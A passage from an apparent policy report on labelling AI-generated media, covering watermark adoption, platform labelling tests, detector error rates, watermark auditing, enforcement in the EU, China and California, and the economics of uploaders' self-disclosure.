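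Email authentication is a closer precedent for marking by the AI system than CAN-SPAM's advertising notice is, because mail servers add DKIM signatures automatically. Authentication spread quickly under Google's rules, but fraudsters switched to sending from their own domains and from stolen accounts.

If a user removes the mark before posting a picture, the provider has still done what Article 50(2) requires. A business that then publishes a deep fake without disclosing it breaks Article 50(4). But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a private individual who posts the same picture may not break Article 50 at all. In that case, no compliance figures would count the missing mark.

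Marking by the provider could still help investigators when a careless forger leaves the mark in place. They could identify the system that made the picture, and the provider might be able to connect it to an account through the unique identifier that California requires. Spam investigators, by contrast, often had only the address of a hijacked computer.

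## Whether marks are applied and reach the viewer

For a social network to label an AI-generated picture automatically, the AI system has to mark the file, the mark has to survive until someone uploads the file, and the platform has to recognise the mark and show a notice. Journalists and researchers have tested this process since 2025 by posting AI media. Platforms labelled about a third of the files in the first test and three-fifths in the latest.

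### How many AI systems mark their output

For their 2025 study of 50 image generators, Rijsbosch and colleagues chose popular systems from Google Search, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They asked each system for a picture of a PhD student and for a deep fake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they searched the files for metadata and for watermarks that had public detectors, and read the providers' documentation.

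| Kind of system | Tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Company using its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App or website using another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Open model running on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App or website that does not say whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |
| All | 50 | 19 |

Five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures. Nine of the 50 added a visible label, but five of those let users remove it, in some cases by paying for a subscription.

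The table weakens the argument that small apps can rely on a large supplier to mark their pictures. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs supplied models to many of these apps and had published watermarking software, yet the researchers often found no watermark in the apps' pictures. They may have missed some watermarks because the detectors for them are private.

The closest repeat since the EU's duty began is much smaller. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular tools on 21 September 2026. They found machine-readable marks in 15 of them, all but the two from Luma.

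That is 88%, but the second sample contains only well-known tools, so the figure doesn't mean that adoption has more than doubled. Five of the ten came from OpenAI, Google, Adobe, Runway and xAI, which had all marked their pictures in the earlier study too. Some marks had become harder to remove, because images from OpenAI and Runway now carried Google's SynthID watermark as well as signed metadata. In 11 of the 15 marked files, however, metadata was the only machine-readable mark the researchers could find.

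The September test came too early to measure compliance with Article 50(2), because providers had until 2 December to mark the output of older systems. Some used that extra time. United Nations University reports that Anthropic first marked the output of models launched from 2 August onwards and left its older models for later.

Compliance will also be hard to measure. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that Article 50 requires neither a shared test for marks nor an independent audit. About 190 signatories of the EU's code have promised to provide detection tools, but in August 2026 Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, found tools for only six of the thirteen companies it checked.

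### How often platforms label AI files

Indicator also published the first large test of platforms' labels in October 2025. Over three weeks, its journalists posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Indicator found that Google and Meta often failed to label files made with their own tools, and that TikTok labelled only files made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the results and said that labelling would improve.

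In March 2026, Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than before. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, an article by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, adds results for the three companies' files.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Whose files it recognised |
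|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of OpenAI's and Google's, none of Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | All of OpenAI's, and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | None of Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised files from two of the three companies, which would explain why both scored 67% if Mantzarlis used about the same number of files from each company. The platforms missed files because of how the AI notice was stored. OpenAI and Google put it in Content Credentials, the signed metadata described earlier, while Meta put it in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn apparently checked only the signed kind and Instagram only the ordinary kind. Pinterest checked both but could not read the more complex version of Content Credentials that Google used.

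IPTC recommends that AI companies write the notice in both places. Article 50(2) names no format and doesn't require this. Formats don't explain every failure, because Indicator found that the device used to upload a file also affected whether it got a label.

In their September test, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues posted their 17 files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight that were videos also on YouTube. They used an empty account with standard settings and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

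| Platform | Uploads | Labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 | 82% |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| X | 17 | 7 | 41% |

Instagram had clearly improved, since it now labelled the files from both Google and OpenAI. YouTube failed to label the one OpenAI video uploaded to it, although it had recognised all of OpenAI's files in March. The platforms labelled all seven uploads of files made with Google's Gemini but only one of seven made with Kling AI, a Chinese tool whose files also had AI metadata. These percentages are rough because they come from so few files, all posted on a single day.

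The platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads (65%) that had a machine-readable mark when the researchers posted them, so about a third of the marked uploads got no label. The platforms also labelled two of the seven uploads from Luma, whose files were unmarked, so they can sometimes identify AI media without a mark.

A label may also be hard to see. In a larger collection of posts, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues found that only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were visible without opening the post's description, while all the labels on TikTok and X were. Andy Parsons, who works on Content Credentials at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes read the metadata for internal purposes and show users nothing.

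### Marks lost between platforms

These tests used files straight from the generator, but people often download a video from one platform and post it on another. When Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original marks were gone. Only the marks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could read tended to survive. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded files, and YouTube sometimes did.

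A user can also accidentally lose the metadata, for example by taking a screenshot. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that good watermarks survive more of these changes. But this helps viewers only if the next platform looks for the watermark and not just the metadata.

### Labels on posts by ordinary users

Researchers can also collect posts from ordinary users, judge which ones contain AI media, and count the labels. The sample then includes posts by people who removed a mark or chose a tool that adds none, so this method is more like the surveys of spam.

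In June 2025, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues) reported that 58% of the AI content in one collection of TikTok posts and 41% in a second had no label. Only three of the thirteen AI posts found on Instagram had a label.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026. They searched for fifteen words about risks to the public, such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and five about AI, such as "deepfake". They examined a random sample of 500 posts by eye and judged 75 to be deep fakes under the EU's definition.

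Of the 43 deep fakes found with the risk-related words, 14 (33%) carried the platform's AI label. With so few posts, the true rate for this kind of material could be from about 20% to 48%. Deep fakes found with the AI-related words had labels more often, which makes sense because someone who tags a video "madewithai" has little reason to hide its origin.

Convincing fakes may be missing from the sample, because the researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs of it. If the people who make the best fakes also remove the marks, the true labelling rate is lower than 33%. But five posts that the researchers could not identify as AI-generated had a platform label, so some convincing fakes are labelled.

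### What China's enforcement figures show

China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the country's internet regulator had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026) calls this the first major enforcement action the regulator had disclosed under the rules.

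In April the regulator also acted against the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI. CapCut and Dreamina can generate media, so enforcement covers AI tools as well as the people who post. According to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), the measures included inquiries, warnings and orders to fix the problem, and the authorities punished the individuals responsible.

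Later figures are less specific. Yicai Global (2026) reported in May that the regulator had removed more than 520,000 short videos since January, in a campaign for better labels on fake and misleading content, and had told 12 major platforms to test and improve their labelling tools. In September, the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) reported that 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps had been removed or penalised. These figures cover harmful uses of AI in general, including impersonation and content harmful to children, so they don't show how many posts lacked a label.

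None of these counts is a compliance rate, because none comes with the total number of AI posts. The February removals would be 11% of unlabelled AI items if people had published 5 million of them, but only 0.1% if they had published 500 million. A rise in penalties could mean that more people were breaking the rules or that the regulator was searching more actively. The figures do show that China enforces its labelling rules, and that it has acted against far more accounts than the number of defendants the FTC has sued over spam.

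### Why these rates differ from the CAN-SPAM figures

Indicator's 33% is not directly comparable to MX Logic's 3% for 2004. MX Logic counted messages from senders who had mostly chosen to leave out what the law required. Indicator's journalists made files with well-known tools and posted them as a test, without hiding anything, so the failures came from the AI companies and the platforms.

Failures of this kind are much easier to fix. LinkedIn could label Meta's images by checking one more metadata field, and it has no reason to help users pass those images off as photographs. Spammers could also have easily added an address and an opt-out, but they expected to lose money by doing so.

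The tests therefore can't show how often platforms would label a determined forger's media, though the rate would probably be much lower. The percentages also don't describe all AI media on a platform, because the testers chose how many files to post from each tool. For instance, if most AI videos on YouTube come from Google's own tools, YouTube's overall labelling rate depends mainly on how well it recognises videos from those tools.

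Advertising provides a closer parallel to CAN-SPAM. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, flagged 3,379 of the advertisers' files as containing AI media, and only two of those (0.06%) disclosed it.

This rate is lower than the 0.3% MX Logic found in the first week of 2004, and it has similar weaknesses. A company that sells detection tools benefits if people think disclosure is failing, and some of the flagged files may be false positives. Many may not have needed a label either, since New York's rule covers only synthetic performers and the EU's covers only deep fakes. Still, about 70% of the AI media was made to look real. Unless the detector was wrong about nearly all of it, well-known brands rarely told viewers they had used AI.

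Platforms in the EU have to report many of their moderation decisions to a public database. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) found about 153 million decisions in the database's "synthetic media" category between September 2023 and April 2026, of which about 1.42 million, or 0.9%, were decisions to label. This percentage could easily be mistaken for the share of AI media that has a label. It is a poor guide to that share because the database mainly records removals and limits on a post's visibility, and doesn't count all the AI posts on a platform or all the labels.

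### Where a legal duty would help most

An example with invented rates shows how moderate losses at each step add up. Suppose AI systems mark 80% of what they make, 70% of the marks survive upload, platforms read 70% of the surviving marks, and they display a label for 80% of those they read. The share of AI items that end up with a label is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.31, or 31%.

| Step | Rate | Items left out of 1,000 | Who can improve it |
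|---|---|---|---|
| AI system marks the item | 80% | 800 | Provider |
| Mark survives upload | 70% | 560 | Provider, user and platform |
| Platform reads the mark | 70% | 392 | Platform, and provider by using a common format |
| Platform displays a label | 80% | 314 | Platform |

Every step succeeds at least 70% of the time, yet more than two-thirds of the items reach viewers without a label. The calculation leaves out labels that uploaders add and those that platforms add without finding a mark.

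The EU's AI Act directly covers the first step. It also affects the next two by requiring providers' marks to be robust and interoperable, but it does not require platforms to read or display them. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce serious risks to the public. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues explain that this law lists labels on deep fakes as one way to do so but does not strictly require them.

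China's rules cover three of the steps. Providers must add the marks, and platforms must check for them and inform viewers. California's law currently requires providers to add marks. Its amendment AB 853, as passed in 2025, will also require large platforms to look for standard provenance data and show users what it contains from January 2027, and will bar them from knowingly removing it.

A duty would raise the total most where the rate is lowest. The next table shows what happens if a law raises one or more of the rates to 95%.

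| Steps raised to 95% | Share of AI items labelled |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Marking only | 37% |
| Survival only | 43% |
| Reading only | 43% |
| Display only | 37% |
| Reading and display | 51% |
| Survival, reading and display | 69% |
| All four | 81% |

Even a very successful duty on providers to mark their output would raise the total by only six percentage points if nothing else changed. A duty on platforms to read and display marks would raise it by 20 points. Real platforms may lose fewer marks than the example assumes, since they labelled 65% of marked uploads in September, compared with 56% in the example. But the large AI companies already mark most of their output, so for their media a duty on platforms would probably still raise the total more than a duty on providers. For small apps, where the 2025 study found few marks, a duty on providers could achieve much more.

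Survival is the hardest step to fix by law. A platform can stop stripping metadata, but it can't stop users from taking screenshots.

Better reading and display of marks would help much less with forgeries whose marks have been deliberately removed. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 items come from ordinary users and 100 from forgers, and only 10% of the forgers' marks survive removal. With the original rates for the other steps, platforms label 282 of the ordinary items and four or five of the forgeries. If a law raises the reading and display rates to 95% each, platforms label 455 ordinary items and seven forgeries, which leaves 93 forgeries unlabeled.

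## What detecting unlabelled AI media would need

A regulator can punish someone for a missing label only after showing that the content needed one. With spam, this was usually easy. Anyone who opened a message could see that it was selling pills and gave no postal address, though not whether the recipient had asked for it. But an AI-generated photograph of a flood may look just like a real one, in which case nobody can tell by looking that it needs a label.

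Software can look for a mark that the AI system left in the file, or use a classifier to estimate from the pixels, sound or wording whether AI made the content. Checking for marks seldom flags genuine content as AI-made, but it misses everything unmarked. Classifiers can examine any file but make more mistakes. A regulator looking for people who removed the marks would have to rely on classifiers.

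### Reading a company's own mark

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) compared the two methods on 200 AI images posted on X in late April 2026 and 200 photographs uploaded to Flickr by 2014. OpenAI's public checking tool, which looks for the SynthID watermark, found it in none of the photographs and in 36 (18%) of the AI images. OpenAI had released the image model days earlier and seems to have started watermarking on 25 April. The tool found the watermark in none of the 145 images posted before that date and in 65% of the 55 posted from then on. Hive, a commercial classifier, detected 84% of the same 200 AI images and flagged none of the photographs.

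Each company's tool recognises only that company's output, so a journalist with a picture of unknown origin has to try one tool after another. EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union site, reviewed the tools available by the summer. OpenAI's could not check video, Google's missed an AI image when someone photographed it on a screen, and Meta's missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. If no tool finds a mark, the picture may still be AI-generated, because it could come from a company without a tool, an older model, or a model that someone runs at home.

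Indicator and the human-rights group WITNESS tested such tools in August 2026, just after the EU's and California's rules began to apply. They chose thirteen companies above the user threshold then in California's law, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the avatar maker HeyGen and the music generator Suno. Seven seemed to have no dedicated public detection tool, although California already required one. In 243 tests, only one company's tool recognised every image that the company's own AI had made. This should be the easiest task, because the company controls both the mark and the detector.

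The EU's code of practice has about 190 signatories, but Indicator counts only 82 that signed the section containing the promise to build a detector. The code may therefore close less of this gap than one would expect from the total.

### Classifying content without a mark

Several groups tested image classifiers in 2026. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) tested five online tools on 15 authentic images of the Iran war and AI-altered versions of them. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) used 79 fakes chosen to be difficult and 21 real photographs. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) used about 21,700 images from X, sorted with the help of volunteers' notes on the posts.

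| Test | Detectors | AI images caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | Hive | 84% | 0% |
| Ali | Three free classifiers | 10%, 80% and 85% | 0%, 11% and 19% |
| Blachez and colleagues | Five online tools | 33% to 100% of heavily altered photographs | 0% to 40% |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Five commercial services | 25% to 99% | 0% to 14% |
| *The Synthetic Media Shift* | Three free classifiers and three general-purpose AI models | 41% to 70% | 15% to 31% |

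The results depend heavily on the pictures. Hive caught 84% of Ali's AI images but only 30% of the difficult ones in VendorBench-100. Detectors also go out of date. RINE, a free classifier in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 and 39% of those from late 2025, while its false positives hardly changed.

A detector can have high overall accuracy and still be useless. In VendorBench-100, 79 of the 100 pictures were fake, so a program that called every picture fake would be 79% accurate. One free classifier was 81% accurate but flagged 19 of the 21 real photographs as fake.

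Edited photographs are harder still, partly because people disagree about what a detector should flag. Blachez and colleagues asked AI tools to improve the lighting in real photographs and blur unnecessary background details. Detectors called between 27% and 93% of the edited pictures AI-generated. Many such edits would probably need no label under the EU's rules, so correctly detecting AI could still lead to a false accusation of breaking the law. By contrast, The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), based on over 1,000 scans, found that most tools missed AI alterations to real images.

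Independent results for video are worse. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises, and on fakes that nine generators made from the first frame of each. Seven research detectors gave a fake a higher score than a real clip only 44% to 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They had managed 68% to 99% on older collections. AI models trained specially for the task caught 46% of the fakes, but only 1.4% after the researchers simulated the effects of reposting.

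These were research systems, and a commercial service might do better. Some research systems also did better on other clips. *RobustSora* (2025) tested ten detectors on a set that included videos from Sora 2 and Kling, and the best was 82% accurate.

Detectors do much better on speech. Podonos, which runs a benchmark for audio detectors, scores them on 4,524 short English clips, half of them real. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, report the October scores on behalf of the winning company. The company's two models each made three errors and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of real clips. Thirteen of the 28 systems were at least 95% accurate. But one commercial system wrongly flagged 54% of the real clips it accepted, and a free one flagged every clip as fake.

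The companies ran most of the commercial detectors themselves, sent in the answers, and could see their scores before agreeing to publish them. The real speech came from public collections of clean recordings, which developers may have used in training. Detectors can perform quite differently on unfamiliar recordings. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a system that wrongly flagged none of the real recordings a competition's organisers had made public, but 11.25% of those they had held back.

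For text, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared several commercial detectors. According to The Decoder, one of them, Pangram, almost never flagged human text as AI or missed AI text on medium and long passages. The paper reports that only Pangram still detected AI text well when the researchers allowed at most 0.5% false positives. The AI passages came from models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. In June 2026, Indicator reported that Pangram often misclassified rhyming text from chatbots.

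### Marks that outsiders cannot test

*Watermarks Without Verification* argues that without a shared test or an independent audit, each company judges its own watermarks. The company can design the watermark, build the detector, choose the score at which it reports a match, decide who may use the detector, and rule on disputes about the result. If the detector attributes a person's own essay to an AI model, that person can challenge the finding only through the company. The detector could make such a finding even if it works as designed, because a model that edits a person's text may leave its watermark there.

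Outsiders can test a published watermarking method but not the version a company runs. For the paper, researchers ran the public code for SynthID-Text, the method that Google uses and Anthropic has adapted, on two freely available models. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, the detector caught 39% of 200-token watermarked passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. It did little better than chance on computer code. Google's and Anthropic's versions may perform better or worse, and either company could turn off the watermark for code without outsiders knowing.

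Some claims can be checked only by inspecting the company's systems. For example, Anthropic says its watermark can't be traced to a customer. But a company could secretly give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by finding the key that matches. No test of the text could rule this out.

The paper therefore recommends that companies release matched texts with and without the watermark, detectors that report scores, and their watermark settings. It also recommends accredited auditors, a shared testing procedure, and a common way to submit text to every company's detector. Companies could release the texts, detectors and settings now, but the other proposals need institutions that do not yet exist. However, the AI Act allows the Commission to make common rules if the code of practice proves inadequate.

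Delbianco and colleagues propose what such an audit could examine. Before releasing a system, the provider would publish a certificate stating which languages, text lengths and amounts of editing it had tested, and the error rates it found. Each later check would produce a signed report with one of three results: watermark supported, not supported, or inconclusive. The provider would monitor the detector and recalibrate it after any important change.

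The provider chooses between the three results by comparing the disputed text with texts whose origin it knows. Suppose it has 499 unmarked texts and 499 marked ones. If two unmarked texts score at least as high as the disputed text, the provider calculates (2 + 1)/(499 + 1) = 0.6%, adding one to each number to count the disputed text itself. This is below a limit of 1%, so the provider rules out "unmarked". If 200 marked texts score no higher than the disputed text, the same calculation gives 201/500, or about 40%. This is above a limit of 10%, so "marked" remains possible and the provider reports "supported". If 20 unmarked texts had scored at least as high as the disputed text, the first figure would have been 4.2%, and the result would have been inconclusive because the provider could not have ruled out either possibility.

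The stricter limit protects people from false attribution, which the researchers consider the worse error, but it leaves many short texts unresolved. In their simulation, with one word in ten replaced, the method found support for the watermark in 24% of marked 200-token texts and was inconclusive for two-thirds. At 3,200 tokens, it found support in 90%.

A certificate can also mislead if people apply it to text unlike the texts used to calibrate the detector. When the researchers calibrated the detector on unedited texts and then replaced 15% of the words, it wrongly returned "not supported" for at least 80% of marked texts. Even a correct "not supported" does not prove that a person wrote the text, since another company's model may have written it.

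Providers could calibrate a classifier for unmarked pictures in the same way, but its error limits would hold only while new pictures resembled those in the calibration sample. A forger who switches to a new generator breaks that condition, as RINE's decline suggests.

### How often an accusation would be right

If AI media is rare, most of the items a detector flags can be genuine, even when its false-positive rate is low. Suppose a platform receives 100 million uploads and 30% of the AI items already have labels. The platform runs a detector on the unlabelled uploads, and it catches 90% of the AI items among them and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones.

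| | If 20% of uploads are AI-made | If 1% are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI items without a label | 14 million | 700,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 12.6 million | 630,000 |
| Genuine items | 80 million | 99 million |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 800,000 | 990,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 94% | 39% |

Both columns use the same detector. When AI items are rare, it flags more genuine uploads than AI items, even if it wrongly flags only 1% of the genuine ones. A detector's score or error rate is therefore not the chance that a particular item is fake, and Delbianco and colleagues would bar reports from presenting it as that chance.

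If only 1% of uploads were AI-made, 86% of a detector's flags would be right at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but fewer than 5% would be right at 13%, the average for the five tools that Blachez and colleagues tested on real photographs. A regulator can't tell from a small test which of these situations applies. Hive flagged none of Ali's 200 genuine images, but by his calculation its true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.83%, at which it would wrongly flag 1.8 million of 99 million genuine uploads. To show by the same method that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,700 genuine images without an error.

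Using several detectors helps if they make different mistakes. In Ali's test of five detectors, 28% of the genuine images were flagged by at least one detector, but only 2% by two or more. Requiring two to agree still caught 91.5% of the AI images. Two free classifiers made all the false flags, 38 and 22 of them. Both flagged the same image in only four cases, about as many as expected if their errors were unrelated. Detectors with similar training might share more errors. Even a 2% false-positive rate would be too high for scanning every upload, because if 1% of uploads were AI-made, only about a third of the flags would be right.

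Better labelling would make the detector's flags less reliable. If 20% of uploads were AI-made and 90% of those had labels, the detector would find 1.8 million unlabelled AI items and wrongly flag 800,000 genuine ones, so the share of correct flags would fall from 94% to 69%. A regulator could avoid much of this by checking only uploads that already look suspicious. If half of the items it checked were AI-made, 99% of the flags would be correct.

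Error rates also matter for measuring compliance. In the example with 1% AI uploads, the detector flags 1.62 million items, although only 700,000 lack a label they should have (assuming the law covers all AI media). A regulator that knew both error rates could correct the total, even without knowing which flags were wrong. But if it relied on a vendor's published false-positive rate of 1.5% when the true rate was 1%, it would estimate only about 140,000 unlabelled AI items, and could conclude that a widely ignored law was working.

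### Evidence, access and appeals

Correctly flagging an item as AI-generated does not prove a violation, because the EU's and New York's rules cover only some AI media and some publishers. An investigator would also have to find out who published the item and why.

A platform might reasonably add a tentative notice based on one detector's result, but a penalty should require more evidence, such as the provider's record of making the file, the uploader's original, or a second detector that works differently. Ali compares this to Scottish criminal law, which requires a second independent source for crucial facts. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends recording which tool someone used, what had happened to the file beforehand, and how uncertain the result was, then checking the original sources.

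To judge such evidence, a court or regulator needs separate false-positive and detection rates, measured on the same kind of media after the compression and editing that files undergo online. The rules for counting hits and misses also have to be public. For example, some text detectors can answer "mixed", and Epoch AI, a research group, counts that answer as a miss when AI wrote the whole passage. A vendor that counted it as a success would report a higher detection rate from the same results. A good score is not enough if users can't understand or obtain the tool. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), from WITNESS, proposes also judging detectors on whether they are explainable, fair, accessible and suited to the local context.

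Outsiders can check these figures only if they have access to the detector, but open access also helps forgers. A forger could alter a picture slightly, submit it again, and repeat until the score fell low enough. *Media Integrity and Authentication* therefore recommends giving only trusted partners access, limiting how often they can use the detector, and hiding its confidence scores. Hiding the scores conflicts with the demand in *Watermarks Without Verification* for detectors that report them. One compromise would be to give accredited testers the scores and require them to publish the error rates, while showing the public only a verdict.

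Companies should not decide alone who counts as trusted. Delbianco and colleagues point out that the EU's code lets companies restrict access to unreliable text detectors, so a company could gain from leaving its detector unreliable.

False accusations can do harm long before any regulator acts. After rumours that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died in a missile strike, he posted a video of himself in a café. According to Blachez and colleagues, users dismissed it by citing a Hive result that gave a 96.9% probability of AI. Other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was real. AFP's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanize' scam* reports that pro-government influencers in Hungary used screenshots from another detector to claim that AI had written an opposition campaign document.

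People who are falsely accused need a way to appeal to someone other than the detector's owner. The reviewer needs evidence besides the detector's result, because running the same detector again would probably repeat the error. In the example where 1% of uploads are AI-generated, if one in twenty of the wrongly accused appealed, the platform would have about 50,000 cases. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take over 8,000 hours.

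A reviewer also cannot rely on looking or listening more carefully. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study of 1,768 people, found that listeners correctly recognised 64% of real recordings, down from 73% in 2021, while their accuracy on fakes barely changed. At that rate, a reviewer who relied on listening alone would reject more than a third of appeals over genuine recordings.

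## What truthful self-certification would need

Regulators would depend much less on detectors if the people who post AI media disclosed it. Platforms such as YouTube and TikTok already ask uploaders to tick a box when AI has made or altered a realistic video. This is self-certification, a statement by senders or uploaders about their own content. The CAN-SPAM advertising notice also relied on it. Uploaders who would rather not tick the box will tick it only if leaving it blank has worse consequences.

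### The uploader's calculation

Someone who cares only about money will label a video if

C < p × F

C is what the label costs the poster, F is the fine for leaving it off, and p is the chance of having to pay that fine. To collect, a regulator has to notice the unlabelled video, find out who posted it, and impose a penalty, so p is the product of the chances of those three steps.

Suppose a seller would lose $50 by labelling a video, because fewer people would watch it, and the fine for not labelling it is $50,000. Real fines can be this large. Bloomberg Law reports that the civil penalty for platforms that break the federal rules on removing sexual deepfakes is $53,088 per violation. Suppose also that the regulator notices half of all unlabelled videos, traces the poster in 2% of those cases, and punishes 5% of the people it traces. Then p = 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000,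 and the expected penalty is $25. On average, the seller saves $25 by not labelling the video.

| What the regulator changes | Noticed | Traced | Punished | Fine | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 2% | 5% | $50,000 | $25 |
| Notices every unlabelled video | 100% | 2% | 5% | $50,000 | $50 |
| Doubles the fine | 50% | 2% | 5% | $100,000 | $50 |
| Punishes half of those it traces | 50% | 2% | 50% | $50,000 | $250 |
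| Traces half of the posters | 50% | 50% | 5% | $50,000 | $625 |

Better tracing helps most because the regulator now traces so few posters. It could trace up to fifty times as many, but it can at most double the share of videos it notices.

A fine of $1.25 million would also raise the expected penalty to $625, but only if sellers could pay it. Few small sellers could, so in practice they would lose at most what they own, and a court may hesitate to ruin someone over a missing label. Very large fines would also frighten honest photographers, because detectors sometimes flag genuine pictures. A regulator that knows who posted a video can collect a modest fine or send a warning.

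Even with better tracing, some people would not label their media. If a fake investment video earns a fraudster $5,000 and a label would eliminate those earnings, an expected penalty of $625 is too small to make labeling worthwhile. To deter the fraudster with a $50,000 fine, the regulator would have to fine the makers of more than one in ten such videos. A fraudster who uses a stolen identity, or lives in a country where the regulator can't collect, has little to fear from any fine. The EU's AI Act may not require private individuals to label at all, in which case they face no fine. People who forget the label or have never heard of the rule don't weigh the fine when they post.

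The $50 is a guess, because researchers disagree about what a label costs a creator. Rijsbosch and colleagues' *Drowning in AI Slop* cites two studies in which engagement could fall when a post had an AI label. But *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. That comparison can't settle whether labels reduce engagement, since creators who label their posts may make different videos from those who don't. If labels cost very little, though, even a small expected penalty should be enough to get people who know the rule to comply.

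### How often influencers declare paid promotion

Influencers, who earn money from their social media following, must tell viewers when a post is an advertisement. They are a good test of the argument for tracing because most want the public to know who they are.

The European Commission and consumer authorities in 24 countries checked 576 influencers for a survey published in early 2024. According to ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities*, 97% had posted commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it. These are percentages of influencers rather than posts, so an influencer who labelled nine advertisements out of ten would not be among the 20%. The authorities selected 358 influencers for further investigation.

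Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) counted posts instead and found a higher rate. For *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025), its staff examined posts from 212 randomly selected Instagram and TikTok accounts and judged 769 to be advertisements, of which 438 (57%) had adequate disclosure. They gave influencers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, so the true rate may be a little lower. Across all the accounts in the study, about four-fifths of the inadequately disclosed ads had no label at all. The rest used words such as "gifted" or "collab", which the ASA considers too vague.

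The rate also varies by subject. The ASA's *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026) reports that only 20% of 276 travel advertisements posted in November 2025 had adequate disclosure. The ASA chose travel because that sector had done badly in the earlier study, so the figure isn't evidence that disclosure has fallen overall.

The authorities could find nearly all of these influencers, yet many still left off the label. Being traceable is therefore not enough to make people comply when violations are unlikely to be noticed or acted on. Suppose a regulator can trace every influencer but notices only 1% of undisclosed advertisements and acts on 5% of those. A $50,000 fine would then give an expected penalty of only $25, the same as for the almost untraceable seller.

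Independent audits of the platforms reveal little about whether influencers declare commercial content truthfully. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a way to declare such content and to show the declaration to viewers. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compared the audit reports on eight platforms and found that the auditors judged all eight compliant. Seven platforms had a dedicated tool, while X relied on hashtags such as "#ad". Only two of the audits looked at how people used the label in a sample of posts, and the only report to give a sample size, LinkedIn's, examined one video. The auditors mostly checked that users had a way to declare commercial content, and did not measure how many influencers used it when they should have.

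### How often uploaders declare AI

*Signals of Provenance* (2025) describes the main platforms' rules on AI media. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic content that AI has generated or significantly altered. If they repeatedly fail to disclose it, YouTube may remove the content or remove them from the programme that pays creators. TikTok also requires disclosure of realistic AI media. Meta requires uploaders to label AI video and audio, but not images.

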